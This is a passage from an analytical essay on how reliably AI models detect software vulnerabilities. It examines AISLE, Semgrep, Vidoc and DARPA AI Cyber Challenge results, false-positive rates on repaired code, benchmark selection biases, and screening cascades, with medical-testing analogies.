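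It is reasonable to be most suspicious of findings that only one model reports. The security company Snyk ran Claude five times on identical tasks and compared its findings with a reference list. Of 158 findings on the list, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of 161 that weren't on it, only 22 did, and 80 appeared just once. The list came from Snyk's own scanner, so a finding that isn't on it may still be real. But agreement between models doesn't guarantee that a finding is real. In Echo's test, all three models initially agreed on eight findings, and seven of those failed the filtering.

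Flaws that are hard for every model make the estimate too low. Suppose that a codebase has 100 easy flaws, of which each model finds 60%, and 900 hard ones, of which each finds 2%. Each model finds 78 flaws on average, and each pair shares about 36, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives about 167 flaws, but there are 1,000. Overlap data also can't reveal flaws that every model is bound to miss, and models do seem to share blind spots. *QuiLL* (2025), which tested an older generation of models, found some known vulnerabilities that nearly every model explained correctly and others that none did.

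The models may also have looked in different places. Smith describes one flaw that only Mythos found. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another kind of attack. The formula allows for chance differences in where the models look, but if each model tends to search particular places, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

Since Echo ran each model only once, some of the disagreement is variation between runs. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each model twice on the same code. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the confirmed findings from its two runs appeared in both. The same measure for an average pair of Echo's models is about 9%. The studies used different code, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the models themselves differ in the flaws they find or the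 false alarms they raise.

These errors don't cancel predictably. The estimate of 296 is best read as a rough guess at how many issues models like these would eventually report in the three projects, including some that aren't real. It excludes flaws that none of these models could find.

Converting the 296 issues into a prevalence requires the projects' sizes, but Echo gave the size of only one, a library of more than 80,000 lines. If we assume that the three projects have 20,000 functions between them and that each issue is in a different function, the prevalence would be 14,800 issues per million functions, or 1,550 counting only the 31 that Echo confirmed as high severity. Both figures are within the range derived from PrimeVul and well above the 100 in the million-function example. They probably overstate the prevalence in ordinary code because Echo deliberately picked popular libraries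 built to read untrusted data.

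## What did tests that handed models the flawed code show?

Whether one function in 10,000 is flawed or one in 34, an alarm multiplies the odds that a function is flawed by the tool's likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. The tests that AISLE published in April 2026 measured only sensitivity for small models. Within days, a reader's objection led the company to measure the false-positive rate as well, on a single repaired function.

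### One function, one call

In each test, Fort sent a model one message and scored the reply. The models had no tools, so they could not run anything or look at the rest of the codebase. For the FreeBSD flaw, Fort gave the models the flawed function, described what it did and said that one of its inputs came from the network. Some messages also included a hint about the kind of behaviour to consider.

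The FreeBSD flaw is a common mistake. The function copies incoming data into a fixed amount of space without checking that it fits. All eight models noticed the missing check and gave roughly the right figure for the space available, so they had identified the cause rather than just answering "vulnerable".

Recognising the OpenBSD flaw takes several steps of reasoning about how numbers behave when they grow too large, and Fort graded the answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model that uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, worked out every step and proposed essentially the real fix. Kimi K2 got an A- for working out some of the steps. The other six ranged from B+ to F. The lowest, Qwen3 32B, called the code "robust to such scenarios", although it had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical.

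Although eight models agreed about the flaw, the sample contains only one flaw. The upper bound Fort conceded applies only to the models' chance of catching a flaw in an autonomous scan, not to their false alarms, because neither test included sound code. Semgrep likewise objected that finding a known flaw again means little unless you know how many false positives came with it.

### A harmless snippet that looks dangerous

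Fort's original post did include one piece of sound code, taken from a public benchmark by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The program discards the text a user types and puts a fixed word in a database command, but it looks like a textbook SQL injection, in which the user's text ends up inside the command. A model passed if it identified that the user's text was discarded and concluded that nobody could currently exploit the code.

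Fort gave the snippet to more than 25 models and described the results as "close to inverse scaling", meaning that smaller models did better than larger ones. GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model in the FreeBSD test, passed, while several much larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI failed.

The trend is weaker in the full list of results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three times, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash failed every time. OpenAI's o3 also passed every time, and the smaller o4-mini passed once in three. All three versions of Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, failed. So did GPT-OSS-120b, which had done best on the OpenBSD flaw. Some small models beat some large ones, so size doesn't guarantee a pass, but that isn't evidence that being small helps.

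Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and newer models do better. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 now passes, and Sonnet 4.6 just about does, although its answer still opened with a warning of a critical flaw. Models may pass partly from memory, since Fort thinks the benchmark was almost certainly in the training data of large models.

### The repaired function

After the post appeared, Chase Brower reported on X that GPT-OSS-20b still flagged a flaw when given the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort called this "a very fair test" and on 9 April added results for both versions, with six models each run three times per version. The repair adds the missing length check, so the correct answer for the repaired version is that it is safe.

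| Model | Alarms on the flawed function | Alarms on the repaired function | Harmless OWASP snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | False alarm |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 4 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | False alarm |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Passed |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Passed |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Passed 4 of 4 |

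The models flagged the flawed function in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12 of 18. (Fort only partly tested a seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, which flagged both versions every time.) The models' most common argument for a false alarm was that a negative length could get past the new check. This is wrong because the variable that holds the length can't be negative.

The pooled sensitivity is 100% and the pooled false-positive rate is 67%, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by a likelihood ratio of 100 ÷ 67, or 1.5. If one function in 10,000 is flawed, an alarm raises the chance that the flagged function is flawed to about one in 6,700. Even with PrimeVul's much higher share of flawed functions, 2.96%, an alarm would raise the chance only to about 4.4%.

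Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum thread about AISLE's post, reached the same count. One wrote that the count suggested "terrible specificity", which is correct for this function, and compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw.

Fort again answered that the system around the model has to catch the errors, but also suspected that the prompt had pushed the models towards reporting a flaw. A leading question can produce both a perfect score on flawed code and a bad score on sound code.

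On 14 April AISLE published a test of that answer, Fort's *System Over Model*. It ran the same flawed code and the repaired version through a scanner that adds background information before the search and reviews each finding several times afterwards. This time the models read the entire 1,653-line file. Six models, three of them new, again had three runs each on each version. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the flawed version and raised a false alarm in 1 of 18 on the repaired one, a likelihood ratio of 13. The post also describes a scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel.

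The fairest comparison uses the three models in both tests: GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B. Called directly, the models caught the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired code in 4 of 9. In the scanner, they caught the flaw in 6 of 9 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired code in 1 of 9. Their likelihood ratio rose from 2.25 to 6, but their detections fell by a third.

If the chance of a flaw starts at one in 10,000, an alarm with a ratio of 13 would raise it to only about one in 770. The ratio also overstates the scanner's performance, because Fort counted only alarms about this particular flaw. A model's complaint about something else in the repaired file did not count as a false positive, but in real use someone would have to check it.

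### How little three runs prove

A defender of small models could set aside the pooled figure for the six models and point to GPT-OSS-120b alone, since a user can choose which model to run. GPT-OSS-120b never flagged the repaired function, so on these runs its false-positive rate is zero and its likelihood ratio is infinite. With a false-positive rate of zero, every alarm it raised would be real.

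Three runs can't support that. Suppose that the model really flags sound code with probability *p*, and that the runs are independent. It will then stay silent three times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³. If *p* is 63%, this is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, three runs without a false alarm are compatible with any false-positive rate up to 63%. The general formula is:

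> highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n when n is large

where n is the number of trials, all without a false alarm.

| Trials without a false alarm | Highest false-positive rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Scanning a large codebase requires a false-positive rate near the 1 in 10,000 in the last row. At that rate, about half of the alarms in the million-function example are real. To show that a model is that good, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 sound functions without a single false alarm. Running the model on them once would cost about $3.30, at the $0.11 per million tokens that Fort quotes for the smallest model and assuming 1,000 tokens per function. The tester would then have to check every alarm to find out whether it was false, which would cost more.

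The same limits apply to sensitivity. Three detections out of three are compatible with a model that catches the flaw only 37% of the time.

Ordinary error bars hide this problem. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this method works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually understates the uncertainty dramatically in small ones. If there are no alarms in three runs, the standard formula gives an error bar of zero width, as if the tester knew the false-positive rate exactly.

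GPT-OSS-120b was also the best of six models. If all six had the same false-positive rate of 67% and every run were independent, at least one would complete its three runs without a false alarm about 20% of the time. GPT-OSS-120b's three clean runs in the scanner are some evidence that its record is more than luck. But it raised a false alarm on the OWASP snippet, so it was wrong about one of the two pieces of sound code in its record.

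### Repeated runs are not new functions

Treating repeated runs as independent overstates how much these tests show. Running a model three times on one function measures how consistently it judges that function, but gives very little information about how it would judge another. If a model always gave the same verdict on the same code, a thousand runs would give no more information than one. Counted by function, GPT-OSS-120b reported no flaw in a sample of one repaired function, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 95%.

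Repeated verdicts from real models fall somewhere between perfect consistency and independence. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of the image library Pillow all agreed on 93.1% of 8,115 candidate flaws. Much of that agreement must have been about candidates the model rejected, because only 56 of the 243 different locations reported appeared in all ten scans. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a larger AISLE study from July, also found that repeated passes over the same flaw agreed more often than independent trials would.

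Pooling the six models' results does not solve the problem either, because the models all read the same function and often made the same mistake about negative lengths. If the 18 runs on the repaired function were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate would be about 41% to 87%. Even at 41%, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2.4. The range for sound functions in general is much wider.

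Repeating a test can still show whether a single verdict was a fluke. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar gave the flawed and repaired code to five open-weight set-ups, two of which used the same model with different settings. Four told the versions apart. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, flagged the repaired code as flawed, but cleared it in all six reruns. The same model had missed the original flaw during a scan of about 50 files, but found it in all 17 reruns on the relevant file.

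GPT-OSS-20b was one of the four models that told the versions apart, although it had flagged the repaired code in all three of Fort's direct calls. It also made no mistake on the repaired code in AISLE's scanner. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the instructions, the surrounding material or chance. A model's false-positive rate measured with one set-up therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

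### Other repairs and stronger models

Larger tests show that the difficulty isn't limited to FreeBSD or to small models. In *MultiVer*, Rajan (2026) tested a system built on Claude Opus 4.5, a flagship model from Anthropic, on 100 flawed samples of Python code and 102 repaired ones. Four specialised components examine each sample, and the system flags it if either the security or the correctness component raises an alarm. The system flagged 82.7% of the flawed samples and about 85% (86 of 102) of the repaired ones.

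The likelihood ratio is 82.7 ÷ 85, or about 0.97, so an alarm gives almost no information about which version the system has read. Rajan presents the 82.7% as the best recall on this benchmark and considers the false alarms acceptable in a security audit. But a program that flagged 85% of the samples at random would catch 85% of the flaws, slightly more than this system did. A stricter way of combining the components cut the detections to 37.7% and the false alarms to 35.3%, for a ratio of about 1.07.

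Other models Rajan lists for the benchmark had precisions between 51% and 66%. In a test set split evenly between flawed and repaired code, the likelihood ratio is precision divided by one minus precision, so these models had ratios between about 1.0 and 1.9. AISLE's pooled 1.5 is in the middle of that range.

Rajan attributes the false alarms to the small difference between the versions, often a single added check. The model flags a dangerous operation whether or not the check is there.

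Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, assessed the models' explanations as well as their verdicts. They gave ten models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, 114 pairs of code samples, each containing a flawed version and its repair. Even strong models such as Grok-4 and DeepSeek R1 reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of the pairs. Of all correct verdicts, 30.3% came with a wrong explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, labelled more than 80% of the flawed samples as flawed under the simpler instructions, but identified the right cause in fewer than 10%.

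That result weakens the evidence from any test that scores only a yes or a no. It weakens the evidence from Fort's FreeBSD test less, because the models there had to explain the overflow. It also suggests why models had so much trouble with the repaired version. A model that reacts to code that looks dangerous will correctly flag the flawed version, but it will flag the repaired version for the same reason.

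### How typical is repaired code?

The best reply to the figure of 67% is that most functions in a codebase look nothing like a repaired vulnerability. Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect, in which a test's sensitivity and specificity change with the mix of people who take it. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests make most of their mistakes on people near the borderline between sick and healthy. Some false positives come from conditions that closely resemble the target. For example, a blood protein used to diagnose heart failure may also be high in people with kidney failure. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* also notes much evidence that specificity depends on which other conditions people without the disease have.

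A repaired function is such a borderline case, because it keeps nearly everything that made the original look dangerous. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, when a test is moved from a group where the disease is common to one where it is rare, its specificity typically rises and its sensitivity falls. Moving a code scanner from a set of flawed and repaired functions to a whole codebase is the same kind of change, so its false-positive rate on ordinary functions may well be far below 67%.

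The choice of cases can also make a test look more accurate than it is. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary test for bacterial infection whose developers compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with people from an orthopaedic clinic. The test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%, but in the general population the figures were 72% and 92%. If 10% of patients have an infection, the chance that a positive result is right falls from 78% to 50%. The orthopaedic patients were too easy to tell apart from the infected ones. A tester who chose only very simple functions as the examples without flaws would overstate a code scanner's accuracy in the same way.

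AISLE later found the expected fall in sensitivity. Simecek and colleagues, who call the April test a "much smaller probe", gave ten small or cheap models the files containing 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered, without describing the flaws. The median model found 31% of the 45 flaws in C, the language of the FreeBSD kernel, in four passes with added background information. GPT-OSS-20b, which had caught the FreeBSD flaw every time when given the function directly, found 40 of the 95. Every file in the benchmark contains a flaw, so the study could not measure a false-positive rate, as Simecek and colleagues acknowledge.

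The reply about hard cases works only if such cases are very rare. In the earlier example of a million functions with 100 flaws, if a model catches every flaw, flags 67% of the sound functions that look like flawed ones, and flags nothing else, it can raise at most 100 false alarms for at least half of its alarms to be real. The codebase can therefore contain only about 150 look-alikes. Any function that handles risky data and checks it properly could be a look-alike, even if it never had a flaw.

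In an old project, false alarms on repaired code alone could exceed that allowance. Suppose that each of curl's 188 published vulnerabilities left behind one repaired function, and that a model flagged those functions as often as AISLE's six models flagged the repaired FreeBSD function. The model would raise about 125 false alarms on them. Some of those functions may have been heavily rewritten since, so the number is only an illustration.

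A low false-positive rate may also distinguish the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an AI research group, accepted that small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. It concluded that Mythos's advantage in discovery probably lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which findings matter. The evidence for this came largely from companies and maintainers who had seen Mythos's findings, including the internet company Cloudflare and the curl project, and the review had no direct measurement of the false-positive rate. AISLE's repaired-code tests can't settle the comparison because neither included Mythos.

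## Do results on known or planted flaws carry over to unguided search?

A tester who shows a model one flawed function has already done the searching. In 2026, several groups ran tests that gave models less help. When they tested models on flaws that Mythos had found, they still named the file to examine. None of those tests was a fully unguided search, but they show how much of the models' success depended on the hints.

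### From one function to a whole file

Semgrep's April experiment used the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws as Fort's tests. Five models each read the whole file eight times, and then the flawed function alone eight times. The table shows how many runs had a model report the flaw at least in part. "First" means the flawed function was the model's main finding, and "lower" means the model mentioned it but led with a different bug.

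| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function alone | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 7 lower | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 first | 8 | 2 lower | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4 | 1 lower | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 lower | 7 | 1 first, 7 lower | 8 |
| All five, of 40 runs | 2 first, 8 lower | 35 | 1 first, 10 lower | 31 |

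With the whole file, the models put the right function first in 3 of 80 runs and mentioned it lower down in another 18. With the function alone, they reported the flaw in 66 of 80. That second figure is generous, because a model that sees only one function can hardly blame the wrong one. Only 3 of the 40 OpenBSD runs on the function named all three components of the flaw and also concluded that the code was vulnerable. (DeepSeek named all three in one more run, then called the code safe.)

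These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run results, which the text of its post sometimes contradicts. The text reports five misses and three empty replies for DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function, but those are its results on the whole file. Given only the function, DeepSeek identified the right flaw four times, reported another bug once and returned nothing three times. The post also says that no model reliably found the right main finding even when shown the function, but all three flagship models did so in every FreeBSD run. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the post's more negative account, writing that the models "still mostly failed" when shown the function. That is wrong for FreeBSD, and true for OpenBSD only if a hit requires the complete explanation.

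Semgrep told the models to "find the vulnerability", which assumes there is one. In 71 of the 74 whole-file runs that produced an answer, the first finding was something other than the target. Semgrep didn't say in its post whether any of those 71 findings was a real flaw, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate from them.

Eight failed runs also can't show that a model would never find a flaw, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 31% per run, at 95% confidence. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs would have a 63% chance of finding the flaw at least once in 100 independent runs. Anthropic spread about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, and its model could execute the software to test its ideas. Semgrep's result therefore shows that one reading of the right file usually fails, which is a much narrower claim than its headline about what the models can find.

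### Letting the model divide the file

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports nearly the opposite headline result with two of the same models. Vidoc, which sells a vulnerability-finding product, ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each on five cases from Anthropic's announcement.

| Case | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
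| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Botan, a cryptography library | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL, a cryptography library | partial | partial |

Vidoc gave the model a file and asked it to plan a review by splitting the file into pieces. Vidoc then started a separate agent on each piece, and each agent could also read other files. The agent that found the FreeBSD flaw was given piece 30 of 42, which was the flawed function. Its instructions included the line numbers, but those came from the model's own plan, not from someone who knew the answer.

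This probably explains most of the disagreement with Semgrep. In Semgrep's test, Opus 4.6 never put either flaw first when it read a whole file, but it reported both in every run when it read the function alone. Vidoc's procedure automatically turns the harder whole-file task into the easier one, which is good evidence for Fort's claim that software around a model can supply the isolated code.

The procedure also splits the rest of the file into 41 other pieces, and Vidoc did not publish how many flaws the agents reported in them. If we assume that each agent wrongly flags sound code 5% of the time, the FreeBSD file would produce about two false alarms alongside the real one. A project with 5,000 files of that size would produce about 10,500 false alarms. Vidoc says scanning one file cost less than $30, and acknowledges that validating and prioritising the output is the hard part.

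Vidoc's results are not evidence about weak models either, because they came from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were flagship products. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presented them together with AISLE's results under a headline about small open models.

### Nine flaws, one run each

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a benchmark from the blog *I've done some things*, makes the cleanest comparison between recognition and search because it used the same nine flaws for both. Mythos had found all nine. Several models could identify each flaw when pointed at it and told what to look for. In the benchmark itself, each model was told only which file to examine, though it could read the rest of the project.

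OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and MiMo, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had the best complete result, finding 4 of 9 flaws. GPT-5.5 Pro ranked higher, at 50%, but only because its $100 budget ran out after four cases. In June the blogger added a small version of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, which also found four. It got extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing, and it found its fourth flaw, a hard one, while the blogger was still adjusting the set-up. The blogger suspects other models would also improve with more tries.

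Models that could explain all nine flaws when shown them found fewer than half when they had to search a single file. The ranking of the models is much less certain, because each model had only one run per flaw and four successes in nine cases are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 79%. The blog also reports 100% precision for the leading models, but if a model made only four reports, all correct, its true precision could still be as low as 47%. Every file in the test contained a flaw, so the benchmark could not measure how often the models would report a flaw in a sound file.

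The blogger argues that naming the file is no hint, since auditors normally go through every file in a project. That describes the method fairly, but the auditor also has to go through thousands of files without flaws and deal with any false alarms the model reports in them.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested a similar set-up more strictly. They gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, with three attempts per flaw and tools for reading the code. The models found the target in 6 of 54 attempts, and none found the OpenBSD flaw. GPT-5.5 had five of the successes and Kimi K2 had none. The paper calls the third model Claude Opus 4.7 but lists an identifier dated May 2025, which belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4, so its single success shows little about newer models.

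The models usually reported a flaw even when they missed the target. They submitted 53 findings, of which six matched the target and one matched a different Mythos flaw in the same file. Many of the other 46 were plausible, and some passed a separate review by a language model. David and Gervais checked whether each finding matched the known flaw, so some of the 46 may be other real flaws. They recommend adding files without flaws to such tests, because a benchmark made only of flawed files can make guessing look more useful than it is.

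### What counts as a hit

Opus 4.6's score on the whole FreeBSD file depends almost entirely on the scoring rule. It got 0 of 8 if the flaw has to be its main finding, and 7 of 8 if a mention anywhere in the answer is enough. For Qwen on OpenBSD, the two scores are 1 and 8.

The strict rule suits a user who will check only the top finding from each file, while the lenient rule suits one who will do the extra work of checking every finding. Counting every mention raises the sensitivity in Semgrep's whole-file runs from 4% to 26%, but Semgrep doesn't report the total number of findings the models listed, so we don't know how much extra checking those hits would require.

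AISLE's study of 95 flaws shows how many findings must be checked for each success. Simecek and colleagues allowed up to five findings per pass and four passes per flaw, and counted a success if any finding that survived review matched the flaw. The best model found 65 of the 95. Without the added background information, the ten models produced 1,664 different findings and 493 successes, or 3.4 findings per success. With it, they produced 424 more findings but only 21 more successes, or about 20 extra findings per extra success. The gain of 21 is small enough to be due to chance.

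The ratio of 3.4 applies to files that all contain a flaw. The models made about 1.2 unmatched findings for each set of files they examined. Suppose they made the same number on files without flaws, and only one set in 100 contained a flaw. A reviewer would then have to check about 240 findings per success, rather than 3.4. Ordinary files are probably simpler than those in the benchmark and would produce fewer findings. Some of the unmatched findings may also be real, so Simecek and colleagues avoid calling them false positives.

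Tests also differ in how much of the explanation has to be right. *Antaeus* (2026), a study of flaws in program logic, warns that a tool may flag the right function for the wrong reason. In Vidoc's closest run on wolfSSL, for example, the model noticed a missing check in the right place but concluded that data of the wrong length could get through. The actual flaw was that the program accepted unsuitable cryptographic methods. Vidoc called this result partial. A test that scored only the location would have counted it as a success, and a developer who acted on the explanation might have repaired the wrong thing.

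A model can score well by flagging nearly everything, even when the score takes false alarms into account. Many benchmarks report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested models on flawed functions and their repaired versions. A program that flags every function in such a set gets an F1 of 0.67.

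In their main set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the flawed functions and 84% of the repaired ones, while Opus 4.8 flagged 71% and 55%. Their likelihood ratios are therefore about 1.11 and 1.29, so an alarm from Opus 4.8 is more informative. Yet GPT-5.2 has the higher F1 score, at 0.67 against 0.63. Across seven models and six benchmarks, F1 closely followed how often a model flagged both versions and had almost no relation to how often it classified both correctly.

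### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

Planting flaws solves one problem with these tests, because the organisers know how many there are to find. The largest such test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA. In the final in August 2025, seven automated systems searched real open-source projects without human help.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which made the share 77%, and later corrected the total. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, though *SoK*, a later study of the competition, counts 25.

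This comes much closer to discovery than the tests on Mythos's flaws. In 33 of the 63 cases, the systems had to search a whole codebase. To score for a find, they also had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, so a plausible description was not enough. For the other 30, the organisers pointed the systems to the recent code changes that contained the flaws.

DARPA put the average cost per task in its AI Cyber Challenge at about $152. That is a fair average for the competition's tasks, but it isn't the cost of discovering a vulnerability. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, defines a success for this purpose as a proof of a flaw, a repair, a correct judgement on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. Computing and model use for the final round cost $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of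 the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count, including the cost of the repairs.

The 86% is little evidence of what weak models can do, or of what language models can do on their own. Most teams relied heavily on commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, combined with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. *SoK* found that a standard fuzzer with no language model could trigger 34 of the 63 planted flaws within six hours, when started at the right entry point. The competing systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer could not, and *SoK* attributes most of that improvement to the language models. Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, avoided the most expensive reasoning models and split the work into small, well-defined tasks.

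### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

The competition's organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities. Each flaw had to cause a detectable failure through one of the project's test entry points. Many natural flaws never cause such a failure. For example, Botan's flaw made the library trust a forged certificate while the program kept running normally. In AISLE's set of 95 natural flaws, 37 involve mistakes in checking who a user is or what they may do. A competition that requires a crash or similar signal will include few of these.

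Some planted flaws were also unusually easy to see. *SoK* describes three that were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions. The code changes that contained planted flaws were at most 1,407 lines long, while those without any ran from 3,200 lines to more than a million. A system that concentrated on short changes would therefore have done well even without understanding the code. Of the 22 flaws that the systems found and the fuzzer could not, 15 were in code changes.

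Natural flaws have also survived earlier searches. The competition took its projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source software, or added them to it. If a standard fuzzer could trigger a natural flaw in a long-standing OSS-Fuzz project within six hours, somebody would probably have found it already. Newly planted flaws have not been through those searches, and a standard fuzzer could trigger more than half of the competition's within six hours. A system will therefore probably find a larger share of planted flaws than of the natural flaws that remain in the same code.

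The organisers also decide how common the flaws are. They put five into shadowsocks-libev, which has 19,000 lines, and twelve into Wireshark, which has 4.9 million. That is one flaw per 3,800 lines in shadowsocks-libev and one per 408,000 in Wireshark, about a hundredfold difference. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, rises and falls with prevalence, so precision in a competition can't predict precision in an ordinary project.

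The scoring was also lenient about wrong reports. A team lost only about 6% of its score on a challenge if half of its submissions were wrong. Theori, a security company, came third with 44% of its submissions correct. A small penalty makes sense in a contest meant to encourage experiments, especially when a machine can check most submissions, but a volunteer who has to read the reports would want a much larger one.

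The results still have some value. DARPA (2024) reported that the semifinal systems found 22 planted flaws and one natural one. A year later, the totals were 54 and at least 18, so success on both kinds rose together. Part of the increase in natural finds must come from the growth in the number of projects searched, from 5 to 28. But nobody knows how many natural flaws those projects contained. If there were 200 (an assumption), 18 finds would be 9% of them, compared with the 86% of planted flaws that the systems found.

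### Flaws that somebody has already found

Test sets of natural flaws have a different bias, which depends on who found the flaws. Suppose a codebase has 1,000 flaws and two equally good models each independently find 30% of them. If a tester builds a benchmark from the 300 flaws the first model found, that model will score 100% and the second about 30%. A benchmark built from the second model's finds would reverse the scores.

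On any benchmark built from flaws that Mythos found, Mythos gets full marks by construction, and no other model can beat it, however many flaws that model finds elsewhere. Other models' low scores in *Will It Mythos?* and in David and Gervais's study are therefore weak evidence that Mythos is better. AISLE's benchmark favours AISLE's own system for the same reason. Being first to find a flaw may also reflect effort more than skill. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found the same flaws, and that the rise in discoveries could partly reflect spending, since Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos.

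Other filters make the flaws easier or harder than usual. Anthropic chose its examples to show what Mythos could do, which probably favoured difficult ones. *Will It Mythos?* then removed any flaws that Opus 4.7 could not understand when shown them. David and Gervais needed a public fix to check answers against, so they had to leave out the browser flaws and any others that were still secret.

Published flaws can also enter a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. This is unlikely to have affected DeepSeek R1 in Semgrep's test, because the version Semgrep used dates from May 2025, almost a year before Anthropic's announcement. The blogger believes that the nine flaws are too recent to be in any tested model's training data. The models had internet access during the test, although the blogger saw no sign that they looked anything up.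 Simecek and colleagues can't rule out memorisation for their 95 public flaws. DARPA's organisers avoided the problem by writing new flaws, but DARPA then began publishing the competition's challenges, so later models may have been trained on them.

The flaws still left in a program may also differ from those already found. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that the first AI tools to examine curl had many more bugs to find, and easier ones, and that finding new ones was slowly getting harder. Suppose that a model catches 60% of easy flaws and 2% of hard ones. It would score 60% on a benchmark of easy flaws from curl's past, but in the current version, with the easy flaws already found by other tools and fixed, it would find 2% of the rest.

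## How does a chain of checks change the arithmetic?

Fort answers complaints about small models' false alarms by saying that the system around the model removes them. Such a system is a screening cascade, a series of tests in which each stage passes on only the items it flags. A cascade can turn a poor test into a useful one. How well it works depends on the error rates of its stages and on whether later stages repeat the first stage's mistakes.

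### Multiplying the rates

Suppose that two tests run one after the other, and that an item counts as flagged only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

> combined sensitivity = first sensitivity × second sensitivity
>
> combined false-positive rate = first false-positive rate × second false-positive rate

*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives the same rules in terms of specificity. It recommends putting a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one second. The second test can be slower and more expensive because only people who test positive on the first one take it.

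The rule requires the two tests to be independent given whether a function is flawed. Among sound functions, the second test must be no more likely to flag those the first test flagged than those it passed. The same must hold among flawed functions. The tests will still agree more often than chance across a whole codebase, because both respond to real flaws, but this does not violate the rule.

Multiplication also lowers the chain's overall sensitivity, because each added stage misses some real flaws and later stages can't recover them.

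### Newborn screening for cystic fibrosis

Queensland, Australia, screens newborns for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs and impairs digestion. *Improving Severe Combined Immunodeficiency and Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening* (Shum, Pretorius and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of results for 58,062 babies.

The first test measures a protein in a dried spot of blood, and it flagged 1,452 babies. Nineteen were lost to follow-up, and the laboratory checked the other 1,433 samples for 50 common variants of the gene behind the disease. It found at least one variant in about 180 babies, who then had a sweat test, the diagnostic test for the disease. Eighteen counted as cases, including five with an inconclusive diagnosis that needs follow-up. The programme missed one affected baby.

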